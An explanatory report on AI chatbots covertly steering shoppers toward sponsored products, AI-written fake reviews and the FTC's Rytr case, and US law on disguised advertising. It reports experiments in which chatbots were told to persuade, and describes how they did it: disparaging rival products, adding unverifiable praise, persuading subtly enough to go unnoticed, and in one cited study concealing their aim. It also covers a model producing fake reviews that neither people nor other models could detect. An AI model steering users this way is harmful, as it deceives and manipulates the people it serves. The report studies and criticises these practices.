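The search group is a weak baseline because top placement barely improved on the 20% expected from chance. Sponsored listings in a real shop may do better, since advertisers can choose which searches to appear in. The chat group with placement is a fairer comparison for plain persuasion because both groups used the same interface, and plain persuasion still led by 344 shoppers per thousand.

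Under plain persuasion, the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. No two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and Salvi and colleagues suggest that leading models in general can steer buyers this way. All five models could steer people, but they may not have been equally good at it. With only about 80 people per model, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 15 points.

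### What the chatbots wrote

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers listed eleven tactics. Three LLMs then checked each book description for these tactics, and a tactic counted only if all three found it.

Under plain persuasion, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. They also more often linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes (by 65 points) and added praise that nobody could verify from the catalogue, such as a claim about what critics thought (by 43 points). Provably false claims were only 3 points more common. The sponsored descriptions were 67 words longer on average.

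The other books got much colder treatment. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common in their descriptions, and flat, minimal wording was 42 points more common. A chatbot working for the seller of the Aldermoor throw might write:

> The Aldermoor is just right for the cold evenings you mentioned, and your dog will love it too. The Fenwick is nicely made, though some people find it heavy. The Corrie is a grey wool blanket.

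Every sentence here could be true. But the shopper learns that the Fenwick may be heavy without learning whether the Aldermoor is lighter, and gets no reason to consider the Corrie.

The researchers then estimated how closely each tactic was associated with people's choices, using the 1,207 conversations in the three persuasion groups:

*Y* = *α* + Σ *β*k Δk + controls

*Y* is 1 if the person chose a sponsored book and 0 if not. Δk is the difference in how often the chatbot used tactic *k* for sponsored and other books, from 0 for equal treatment to 1 for treatment that entirely favours sponsored books. *β*k is the change in the probability of choosing a sponsored book associated with Δk rising from 0 to 1. The controls account for the group and the model.

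Caveats about the other books had the strongest clear association, at 20.9 percentage points, followed by thin descriptions of those books at 18.9 and personalisation at 11.8. Under plain persuasion, caveats were 55 points more common for the other books, so their association amounts to a rise of about 11 points in practice (0.55 × 20.9). Superlatives had no detectable association, but the chatbots used them so consistently for sponsored books that there was little variation to study.

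Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots persuaded people more by running down the alternatives than by praising the sponsored books. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is only correlational. The researchers randomly assigned the instruction to persuade, so they can say that it changed people's choices, but the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation.

Suppose a reader asks for a novel about first contact with aliens, and the only such novel among the five results happens to be sponsored. The chatbot can truthfully say that this book fits the request and warn that the other four do not. The reader picks it, as they probably would have from a plain list, but in the data the caveats and personalisation seem to have caused the sale. A better test would randomly instruct some chatbots only to praise the sponsored book and others only to criticise its rivals.

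The LLMs that identified the tactics could also see which books were sponsored. They were instructed to ignore this, but it may still have influenced borderline cases. It doesn't affect the difference in length, because counting words takes no judgement.

Subtlety made the chatbots less effective, reducing the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 20.5 percentage points. The gap in thin descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and the gap in personalisation from 65 to 33. Differences in tactics and language statistically account for over 90% of the drop in sponsored choices, although this estimate relies on the same correlations. A seller who wants to avoid suspicion apparently has to let the chatbot describe competing products more fairly.

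### Who noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favored.

| Group | Reported any bias | Share of the books they named that were sponsored | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
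| Plain persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The combined score averages accuracy over everyone in a group, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero. For plain persuasion, it is roughly 22.3% of 80.1%, or about 18%. The researchers' headline claim that fewer than 10% detected subtle persuasion uses this score, but 14.6% of that group reported some bias. That was not significantly more than the 10.7% in the chat group with placement, where the chatbot did not try to persuade anyone. However, those who reported bias under subtle persuasion were much better at naming the right books than those who reported it in the placement group, so some of them had evidently noticed the steering.

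The question about bias probably missed some people who knew the chatbot was promoting books. About 60% of the labelled group reported no bias, even though the researchers had warned them about the promotion and labelled every sponsored book. Some may have overlooked the labels, but others probably didn't think of a declared promotion as bias. Some people in the plain persuasion group may also have noticed the chatbot pushing a book and thought this was normal for a shop.

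The figure was much higher in an earlier experiment that used a different question. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had 528 people in the UK talk to GPT-4 about two Haruki Murakami novels, one of which the chatbot was promoting. When asked whether the chatbot had tried to influence their choice, 61% said yes. Participants could earn a £2 bonus for answering correctly, and the instructions gave them a strong hint by explaining that the chatbot served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others.

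People who noticed the steering were still significantly more likely to choose the promoted novel. Overall, about 36% of people would have switched their choice if the chatbot had promoted the other book. This figure compares chatbots promoting opposite books, so the effect relative to a neutral chatbot would be smaller. The purchase was also hypothetical.

Werner and colleagues had told the chatbot not to lie, and in one conversation it promoted a book while saying little that was false. A reader said they liked fantasy and crime novels. The chatbot said that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy, but it praised the reader's "adventurous spirit" and recommended *Norwegian Wood*, the book it was promoting, as a change from their usual genres.

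People also overlook ads placed inside ordinary chatbot answers. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 people each used one of three chatbots. One had no ads, one had hidden ads and one had labelled ads, and participants used them for everyday online tasks without knowing the study was about advertising (AIhub, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, 2026). Even among those shown labelled ads, 49.15% noticed no ads. Since only about 60 people used each chatbot, the true share could be more than 10 percentage points higher or lower.

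People rated answers with hidden ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. When the ads were labeled, people found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. These are ratings of the chatbot, so they don't show whether the ads would have sold anything.

### The book or the dollar

In Salvi and colleagues' experiments, steering did not detectably change how many people kept their book when offered $1 instead. The share who kept it was 33.1% in the search group, 30.3% in the chat group with placement, 37.6% with plain persuasion, 38.7% with labelled persuasion and 38.2% with subtle persuasion.

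The researchers take this to mean that the chatbots produced "genuine conviction", because people who had been pushed into a choice would readily have given it up. The results support part of this. Plain persuasion is unlikely to have caused a large drop in how many people wanted their book compared with search, since the interval after correction for multiple comparisons runs from a fall of 4.7 points to a rise of 13.8.

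People's choices hardly suggest that the chatbot made them enthusiastic about the books. More than 60% of the plain persuasion group gave up a book for $1, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Most people in every group did the same, despite saying that they would probably read the book within a month. They may have wanted money immediately rather than a book later.

The offer also shows only whether someone valued a book at more than $1. A reader steered to a book they valued at $2, instead of one they valued at $6, would still keep it. People decided before reading a page, so the value they put on the book depended partly on the chatbot's description. Someone who believes a misleading description will also want to keep the product, but can still count as deceived under the FTC's test. The lower return rates that Fang and colleagues found are better evidence of satisfaction,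 because those buyers had received the product.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes the result more cautiously, as no significant decline between groups "in that measured outcome". The survey answers fit this reading. People who used a chatbot rated the overall experience higher than people who used search did, but were no more confident that the book suited them.

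When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share of people in the plain persuasion group who kept their book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. Of the roughly 152 who had kept it, 26 took the money this time, while five people switched from the money to the book. In the search group, ten people gave up their book and five switched the other way.

The share still fell by 3.2 points in the chat group with placement, where the chatbot had not argued for any book, so people were not reacting only to persuasive wording. Some people seem to dislike finding any hidden promotion in a chatbot's recommendations.

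### When the promoted product is worse

Every book in the catalogue came from a list of favorites, so the experiment can't show how well a chatbot can sell something bad. In the closest later test, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two invented funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, and the other took 6 units and 3%.

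Someone paying in 100 units at a time is left with 98 × 0.91, or about 89 units, in the first fund and 94 × 0.97, or about 91, in the second. Any growth or loss in the index affects both equally, so the second fund always pays this investor more. For payments of 66 units or less, the first fund is always better. The researchers knew how much each person was paying in, so they could tell which choice was a mistake.

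Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. This rose to 87.2% when a chatbot using GPT-5 mini promoted the better fund and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers who earned a commission had less influence. When they promoted the worse fund, 48.8% of investors still chose the better one. These advisers were ordinary participants. In a smaller test with people who said they were professional financial advisers, the gap between human and chatbot influence was narrower but remained.

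These results answer one objection to the book experiments, that people followed the chatbot only because they would have been happy with any of the books. But choosing the worse fund cost an investor at most about 9 pence with average returns, so few people had much reason to check the arithmetic. Someone investing their savings might be more careful, though a third of the people given no advice also chose the worse fund.

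In ordinary shopping, the worse choice is often a similar product at a higher price. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal ran a laboratory experiment with real purchases to study how chatbot recommendations affect spending. A ProMarket article argues that wrong advice is less dangerous than advice that is "systematically biased in ways consumers cannot easily detect or counteract".

### Why the label did so little

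With the warning and label, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% under plain persuasion. The difference was not statistically significant, but there may still be an effect. The 95% interval, before correction for multiple comparisons, runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1. Plain persuasion had raised the share 41.2 points above the 20% expected from chance, so the warning and label might have removed almost a third of that effect or none of it. The two groups also took part in separate experiments about three weeks apart, so small differences in who signed up could have affected the comparison.

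Even on the most favourable estimate, the chatbot kept most of its influence. One likely reason is that the label appeared only beside the sponsored book, while the chatbot also steered shoppers through its descriptions of the other books. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" next to the Aldermoor throw may discount the praise for it and still believe that the Fenwick is heavy. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the label but didn't take it into account when judging the chatbot's arguments. The chatbots also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

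Responses to the second $1 offer support this explanation. In the labelled group, the share keeping their book fell by 5 points after the researchers explained the experiment, about as much as in the groups without labels. People in the labelled group could already see which books were sponsored, but they had not known how the chatbot was set up to influence them.

Greubel and colleagues found no benefit from a vaguer notice. They told some investors that their bank provided the chatbot and would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of these investors chose the better one, compared with 34.4% of those who did not get the notice. Since the notice did not identify the fund that earned the bonus, even a suspicious investor could not tell which way the advice was likely to be biased.

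A more detailed notice worked better in an experiment on politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Among those who saw no notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. An AI-origin label made no meaningful difference, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Another group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend, how it would argue and that it had to conceal its aim. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points.

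That result may not fully carry over to shopping. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide its aim is more alarming than learning that a shop is trying to sell something, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that detail from the effect of the rest of the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that such notices may have less effect as people get used to them.

It does suggest a better label to test on shoppers. The blanket chatbot could display "The maker of the Aldermoor pays us, and we told this chatbot to favor it over other blankets." Unlike the word "Sponsored", this would give shoppers a reason to doubt the descriptions of all three blankets.

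### From the experiment to real shopping

Several features of the book experiments probably made steering easier than it would be in a shop. The book was free, so participants lost little by choosing badly. The researchers asked them not to look up the books elsewhere, whereas a real shopper can read reviews or ask a second chatbot. Everyone had only one session. A regular customer might become more suspicious after a few disappointing purchases, but might also come to trust the chatbot more.

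The software chose the sponsored books at random, and the chatbots had to promote a sponsored book even if it suited the reader badly. This could have made the effect smaller. A real advertiser would pay to reach people already likely to want its product. That could make the steering more effective but less harmful, because the promoted product would more often be a good match.

*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) offers some evidence from ordinary browsing. After a chatbot recommended a brand that people had not recently searched for or visited, Google searches for the brand rose by 4.3 percentage points, visits to its website by 2.4 points, and visits to its pages on retailers' sites by 1 point. Both researchers work for the company Scrunch AI. They could not see purchases, and they did not randomly assign the recommendations, so people who were already becoming interested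 in a brand may have been more likely to have a conversation in which it came up.

These effects are much smaller than the 38.8 points in the book experiments, but the outcome measured was harder to achieve. The people Iannelli and Ai followed had to leave the conversation and look for the brand themselves, while Salvi and colleagues' participants had come to choose a book and only had to click on one.

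Shoppers may be able to protect themselves by changing what they ask for. In an earlier test, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when the company running them gently nudged them to do so. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test and added short prompts that a user could type to resist the steering. The best prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models.

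As the paper's title suggests, asking for a table can work. A table with the same columns for every product makes it harder to describe one warmly and dismiss the rest in a few words. However, the paper tested models rather than shoppers, and the models were only gently nudged. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots, which were told to persuade people strongly, might have filled in such a table selectively.

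## AI-written product reviews and the Rytr case

Ads, sales emails and a shop's chatbot all come from a seller, and most buyers make some allowance for that. A review seems to come from another buyer, who has used the product and gains nothing by praising it. A shopper may dismiss a claim on the shop's page that the Aldermoor throw stays warm after fifty washes as sales talk, but a review that begins "I've washed mine every week since October" reads as a report of something that happened. If the reviewer doesn't exist, the shopper has a false belief about who is speaking, and any false belief about the throw follows from that one.

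Reviews are also more persuasive when there are many of them. Forty buyers who agree are much better evidence than one, provided they formed their opinions separately. An LLM can write forty reviews in a few minutes, each in a different voice, but together they provide no more evidence than the seller's own claims.

### Fifty reviews and 288 judges

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether people can tell AI-written reviews from real ones. They measured features such as length, slang and spelling mistakes in a random sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then gave OpenAI's o1 model information about real products and detailed instructions for imitating those features. The instructions asked for about five mistakes in every ten reviews, and for memories suggesting that the reviewer had used the product.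 The test used 25 of o1's reviews and 25 picked at random from the Amazon sample.

The judges were 288 adults in the UK. They imagined they worked in Amazon's quality assurance department and marked each of the 50 reviews as human-written or AI-generated. Seven LLMs each did the same task three times.

| Judge | Human reviews identified | AI reviews identified |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65.8% | 35.8% |
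| ChatGPT o1 | 100% | 1.3% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 89.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 86.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 30.7% |

People correctly judged whether a review was written by a human or an AI 50.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They called 65.8% of the human reviews human, but also 64.2% of the AI ones. Confident people were no more accurate than hesitant ones, and experience with LLMs didn't help. None of the LLMs tested did meaningfully better than guessing, and DeepSeek-R1 was right only about 35% of the time. The o1 model, which had written the AI reviews, labelled them as AI text in one of 75 attempts.

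People and models made different mistakes. People distrusted praise, so they were better at catching fake reviews with high ratings, but they also rejected more of the genuine ones. They were most likely to miss fakes that were lukewarm or negative, which would suit a seller who wanted to damage a competitor. The models tended to classify long, detailed reviews as real. The fakes averaged 66 words and the real reviews 36, which may explain why some models did worse than chance.

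The result covers 25 fakes written by one model, and a different 25 might have been easier or harder to spot. Some of the "real" reviews may not have been honest. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 UK government study which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. At that rate, two or three of the 25 Amazon reviews would be fake. Unlike the judges, real shoppers can check a reviewer's history, but they aren't usually looking for fakes.

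Special-purpose detectors may do better than a general LLM. Meng and colleagues review earlier research in which a model trained to detect fake reviews did well where people struggled, but other studies suggest that detectors can fail when the LLM that wrote the text is unknown. All seven models in the table date from early 2025 or before. Current models are probably better at detection, but they are also better at writing fakes. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need to verify purchases instead of relying on how a review reads.

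The legal question in the US is whether the reviewer exists, used the product and had the experience described. Even a perfect detector of AI text would not answer this, because a buyer can have an LLM turn honest notes into a true review, and a person can invent a review without any software. The Rytr case was about how far a company that makes writing software is responsible for whether reviews written with it are genuine.

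### What Rytr sold

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that offered 43 kinds of text in 2024, including emails, story plots and Google ads. From April 2021, one option was "Testimonial & Review". The user entered a name and a title, chose a tone such as "convincing" or "critical", and received up to three versions to copy.

The FTC's *Complaint*, announced in September 2024, objected that Rytr's reviews contained specific details unrelated to the user's input. When one user entered "this product" and "dog shampoo", Rytr produced a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, had a shinier coat and was shedding less. Another user entered a few words about a roofing company and got a review that began "I am a roofer by trade". These details would almost certainly be false for whoever posted the review.

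The FTC also said Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of almost one a minute around the clock. Even if every request returned three versions, that subscriber averaged more than 400 requests a day.

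*The Growing AI Conundrum* reports that the Commission voted three to two to accuse Rytr of two violations of Section 5. It alleged that Rytr had given others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers, and that offering the service was unfair. Rytr settled. The final order of December 2024 banned it for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, or promoted for that purpose. The Federal Register (2024) summarises the rest of the order as dealing with record-keeping and compliance, so Rytr paid nothing and could go on selling its other writing tools. It had already withdrawn the review feature.

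Some consumer groups wanted the FTC to go further. The Consumer Federation of America's *Coalition Submits Comments to FTC On Generative AI Fake Review Case* called for remedies that would make AI companies restrict output when a prompt is clearly intended to break the law. Unlike the order, those remedies would have covered ordinary chatbots. Meng and colleagues, for instance, generated their fake reviews by openly asking a general-purpose model for reviews that readers couldn't distinguish from real ones.

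### Three ways to be liable for someone else's deception

The order lasted about a year. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. The Commission set the Rytr order aside on 22 December 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two commissioners who had voted against the case, was chairman by then.

In the new order, the FTC listed at least three situations in which courts and the Commission have held a supplier liable for giving others the means to deceive. It found that the complaint against Rytr described none of them.

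| Situation | Earlier example | What the Commission found missing |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on consumers | A supplier gave retailers a deceptive list price, which they repeated to shoppers | Any allegation that Rytr itself created deceptive marketing, or that anyone used a false review |
| The product is inherently deceptive | Companies made punch boards for retailers' illegal lotteries | A product without honest uses, since Rytr's tool could write a first draft for a real customer to edit |
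| The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive | A watch company knew that a firm licensed to use its name was misleading buyers about who made its clocks | Any allegation that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that users were publishing the reviews or breaking the law with them |

Although Rytr's software made up both the dog and the roofer, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) argues that Rytr created nothing deceptive. The sentence about shedding is true if it comes from someone whose dog sheds less, so a user who falsely posts it as their own experience is the one misrepresenting something.

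That answer works for reviews but not for all AI sales copy. "Pure merino wool" is false about the Aldermoor throw whoever posts it. An AI toolmaker that supplies this line to a shop more closely resembles the supplier with the deceptive list price, though it could still argue that it had no way of knowing what the throw was made of. The Rytr order therefore gives makers of ad-writing tools less protection than it may seem to.

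The allegations came closest to the third situation. No honest customer would have thousands of replica handbags to review, so a company that checked its records would have had good reason to suspect fraud. But the FTC didn't allege that anyone at Rytr had checked, or that the subscriber had posted any of the reviews. The Commission was right that this left a gap, but a better investigation might have filled it. Staff could have searched review sites for text Rytr had generated and asked whether anyone had complained to the company about it.

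The reversal does not free all toolmakers from responsibility for fake reviews, since the Commission accepted that a supplier with knowledge can be liable. No court ruled on either order, so neither is binding precedent for judges, and a future Commission could read the old cases differently.

### The argument over unfairness

In 2024 the majority argued that Rytr's service was also unfair, because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews. In its view, buyers would waste money, honest competitors would lose sales, and nobody could avoid the harm because the reviews looked real. Meng and colleagues' results support the last point, since people who were looking for fakes couldn't find them.

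The Commission replied in 2025 that the complaint didn't show any injury, or even a likely one. Whether shoppers can recognise a fake review matters only if the review reaches them. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it asks a lot of coincidence. Unfairness covers practices that are *likely* to cause injury, and it is hard to think of another reason to generate 83,000 reviews of moving companies. (Someone could have been building a dataset or testing software, but the FTC also described a subscriber who had signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews of a business with the same name.)

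The Commission also faulted the complaint for leaving out the tool's benefits, which must be weighed against the harm under the unfairness test. Holyoak had given the example of a customer who reads the draft about dog shampoo, realises that her own dog is shedding more than before, and corrects the review. Other shoppers then learn something she might not have thought to mention. This could happen, but a tool that displayed the question "Did you notice any change in shedding?" would remind her just as well without making up an answer. A tired customer may also post the finished paragraph without correcting it.

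### A pencil or a punch board

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued more broadly that if a company breaks the law by selling something a customer could use to deceive, then so do the makers of pencils, printers and word processors. He compared the case with *Sony* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that selling video recorders did not violate copyright law, because people could use them lawfully as well as to copy programmes illegally. In *Grokster* (2005), the Court held the makers of file-sharing software responsible because they had distributed it intending to promote infringement. Ferguson concluded that a supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law. He also warned that holding a company liable for a product that helps people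 write could threaten free speech.

The majority's best argument was that Rytr's review option, unlike a pencil, invented a customer's experience from two or three words, and would do so without limit for $29 a month. The majority concluded that the option had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use", meaning none or almost none.

Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the case if that had been true, so the two sides disagreed less about the law than about the product. The dissenters had the better argument about the product. Some people surely used the tool to draft honest reviews, and the FTC had no evidence that they were a negligible share. But Ferguson's comparison with pencils leaves out the invented details, which are the main reason to treat the tool differently. If Rytr had asked users what happened and written only that, it could have kept its honest users and been much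 less useful to fraudsters.

### The rule that still applies

The reversal did not affect the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (16 CFR Part 465), which all five commissioners had supported and which took effect on 21 October 2024. A business violates the rule by writing, creating or selling a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was.

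This ban doesn't mention AI, but it covers AI-written reviews that present invented details as an owner's experience, because such reviews are false on at least one of those three points. An AI-written review based on a real customer's experience is lawful if it is accurate. FTC staff apply the same principle to AI avatars, which companies may use in marketing as long as the testimonials behind them are true.

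The rule also covers testimonials, which are advertising messages that readers are likely to take as a consumer's own opinion or experience. "I've had mine for two winters", on the original page for the Aldermoor throw, is probably one. If so, the seller could face a penalty under the rule as well as an ordinary Section 5 case. But the rule covers false experiences rather than false opinions. A real customer who writes "I love it" without meaning it doesn't bring the seller within the ban on fake reviews, though a seller who pays for praise violates a separate section.

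How much a business must know depends on what it did:

- **Writing, creating or selling a fake review.** The rule sets no separate knowledge requirement. It applies to advertising agencies and review brokers as well as sellers.
- **Buying a review of its own product, getting one from an employee or an employee's close relative, or publishing a testimonial.** The business is liable if it knew or should have known that the text was false. It has no general duty to investigate, but it can't ignore warning signs, such as reviews that appear too soon after purchase or describe the wrong product.
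- **Hosting other people's reviews.** The business is not liable under the ban on fake reviews if hosting is all it does.

Courts can impose civil penalties of up to $53,088 for each knowing violation. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) still listed that maximum in October 2026. Ordinary consumers can't be liable for what they write in reviews. They also can't sue under the rule, though some have brought class actions under state laws.

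### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

For more than a year the FTC brought no public cases under the rule. On the day it set aside the Rytr order, it sent ten companies a letter warning them of possible penalties. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) gave each company five business days to explain how it would comply. The letter template's example of a violation was paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) reports that the letters followed consumer complaints and information from the companies themselves. A company that continues such practices after receiving a letter will find it hard to argue that it didn't know about the rule.

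The first two public cases came in spring 2026. In April the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement sold as a way to make children grow taller. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), the FTC alleged that the company rewarded customers for five-star reviews, had employees post fake ones, and praised itself through fake social media profiles.

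In May the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago-area company. The *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that the company posed as thousands of local repair firms and deceived well over 100,000 customers. One of these supposed firms, Adani Electrical Services, listed the address of a wine bar. Its 37 reviews included five-star ones from "Rory Kendall" and "Betty Curtis", who do not appear in the company's customer database and whose profile pictures were photographs of a professor and a former business executive. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the company was also accused of buying fake reviews.

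DLA Piper (2025) took the warning letters as a sign that the FTC would pursue fake reviews in their own right, not only when it found them in other investigations. The 2026 cases don't yet confirm this, because in both the reviews supported a larger alleged deception, about a supplement that didn't work or a repair firm that didn't exist. A case against a shop that used fake reviews to sell a good blanket would be a better test of the FTC's priorities.

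### Suppressed reviews

A seller can also mislead buyers using only genuine reviews. Suppose 100 people honestly review the Aldermoor throw, and 60 give it five stars and 40 give it one. The average rating is 3.4, but it rises to 5.0 if the shop hides the 40 one-star reviews.

The rule treats review suppression separately from fake reviews. It bans a business from presenting the reviews on its site as most or all of those submitted when it is withholding some for being negative. It also bans anyone from using threats or knowingly false public accusations to get a review removed. Before the rule, the FTC brought such cases under Section 5. In one finalised in 2022, the clothing retailer Fashion Nova paid $4.2 million to settle allegations that it had blocked reviews of fewer than four stars.

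Sellers may still remove reviews that are obscene or irrelevant, that reveal private information, or that they reasonably believe are fake, provided they apply the same criteria to positive and negative reviews. Given Meng and colleagues' experiment, "it sounded like AI" is a poor reason to believe that a review is fake. A shop that used this reason to remove only one-star reviews would be suppressing negative reviews.

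On 24 November 2026 the FTC announced that the fashion retailer Shein would pay $100 million to settle allegations that included misleading customers about product reviews. As D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, the order would prohibit Shein from suppressing negative reviews, and the company did not admit liability. The allegations also covered late deliveries and the origin of cotton, so the sum can't be read as the price of hiding reviews. The money is for compensating customers rather than a civil penalty, and the settlement was still only proposed in early December, according to Hooke (2026), in *Shopped at Shein?*

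### A seller, a writing tool and a platform

Suppose the owner of the blanket shop types "Aldermoor throw" and "warm" into a review-writing tool. It returns "I've washed mine every week since October and it still looks new." She asks for 19 more and posts all 20 on a large shopping platform under invented names.

The owner is liable for creating fake reviews, and she plainly did so knowingly. If a court counted each review as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $1,061,760. A court could set a much lower penalty for a small shop, but even a small fraction of the maximum would be more than the reviews could earn.

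If the owner instead pays a marketing agency to "get some reviews" and the agency uses the tool, the agency is liable for writing them. She is also liable if she knew or should have known they were false. Twenty reviews on the day after the blanket went on sale, all mentioning months of washing, would be a clear warning, but two believable reviews a month might not be.

The toolmaker is probably not liable on these facts. An honest user might also generate twenty drafts about a blanket to compare versions, and the software can also write truthful reviews. The toolmaker could be liable if it advertised the tool as a way to fill a shop with reviews from invented customers, or if it kept serving the owner after the platform reported her fake reviews to it. The second situation would resemble the case of the watch company that knew about its licensee's fraud.

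A harder case is one where a user enters the prompt "write 20 reviews by customers who don't exist" and no employee ever reads it. The Commission's 2025 reasoning doesn't settle whether a company has "reason to know" what is in its own logs. If unread logs don't give it reason to know, a toolmaker is safer not looking, which is a bad incentive. Not knowing is also increasingly a choice, because an LLM could easily flag such prompts.

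The review rule is also hard to apply to toolmakers. It bans "writing" and "selling" reviews, but defines a consumer review as one that has been published, so an owner's unpublished draft doesn't count. Once she posts it, the FTC could argue that the toolmaker helped to create it, but the rule doesn't specify whether supplying the software is enough.

The platform is not liable under the rule for hosting the 20 reviews, even if it invites customers to post and calculates the average rating. It loses that protection if it writes or buys fake reviews itself. It can also be liable for what it says about reviews. In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order against the review platform Sitejabber. The order bans Sitejabber from misrepresenting ratings and reviews or helping others to do so, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Approves Final Order Against AI-Enabled Consumer Review Platform Sitejabber*. A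 platform that promised "every review comes from a verified buyer" would have to make sure this was true.

Consumer Reports (2024) said fake reviews persist partly because of a lack of consequences for platforms that tolerate them. The hosting exemption spares sites from investigating millions of reviews, but it also means the platform has no duty to try to catch the owner, though it is the company best able to do so. It can check whether "Rory Kendall" ever bought a blanket, while the toolmaker sees only a draft and the shopper only the finished review.

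## Hidden steering of chatbot answers under US federal law

A paid recommendation in a chatbot's answer can mislead in the same way as a fake review, because both look like advice from someone with nothing to sell. The FTC had rules against disguised advertising long before chatbots existed. In July 2026 it also proposed a policy on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers. The older rules already cover most hidden selling by chatbots and have a stronger legal basis than the proposal.

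### Ads that look like something else

The FTC adopted its policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements in December 2015, when publishers were running paid articles in the style of their own journalism. Under this policy, an ad whose product claims are all true is still deceptive if its format leads reasonable consumers to think that it is impartial or comes from someone other than the advertiser. The FTC considers how closely the ad resembles the content around it and what readers expect of that content. It treats a false impression about an ad's source as material, because people give less weight to praise from a seller.

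An obvious ad needs no label. In guidance published alongside the statement, FTC staff recommended labeling less obvious ads, such as a paid "ten best blankets" article, with plain terms like "Ad" or "Paid Advertisement". The staff warned that readers might take "Sponsored by" to mean that a company had funded an article without influencing it.

FTC staff applied the same idea to rankings in letters to search engines in 2002 and 2013. People ordinarily expect a search engine to rank results by relevance rather than payment, so it has to mark the paid ones clearly. The 2013 letter also covered spoken results, so a search engine that reads out a paid restaurant listing, for example, should say aloud that it is an ad.

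In 2020 the FTC alleged that LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, called its rankings objective while selling places in them. LendEDU paid $350,000 to settle the case. A shop does much the same thing if its chatbot chooses "the best blanket for you" based on who paid.

### What a disclosure has to do

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, cover advertising that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. A connection between the endorser and the seller, typically payment, needs a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure if the audience would not expect it and it could affect how far people trust the endorsement.

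The FTC says the disclosure should be "difficult to miss" and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Online, it should be unavoidable, so readers should not have to follow a link to find it. A spoken claim needs a spoken disclosure. Nothing else in the message should contradict the disclosure. If an ad targets a particular group, such as older people, the FTC considers whether that group would notice and understand the disclosure. Endorsers don't have to reveal how much they were paid, but they have to describe the connection well enough for people to judge its importance.

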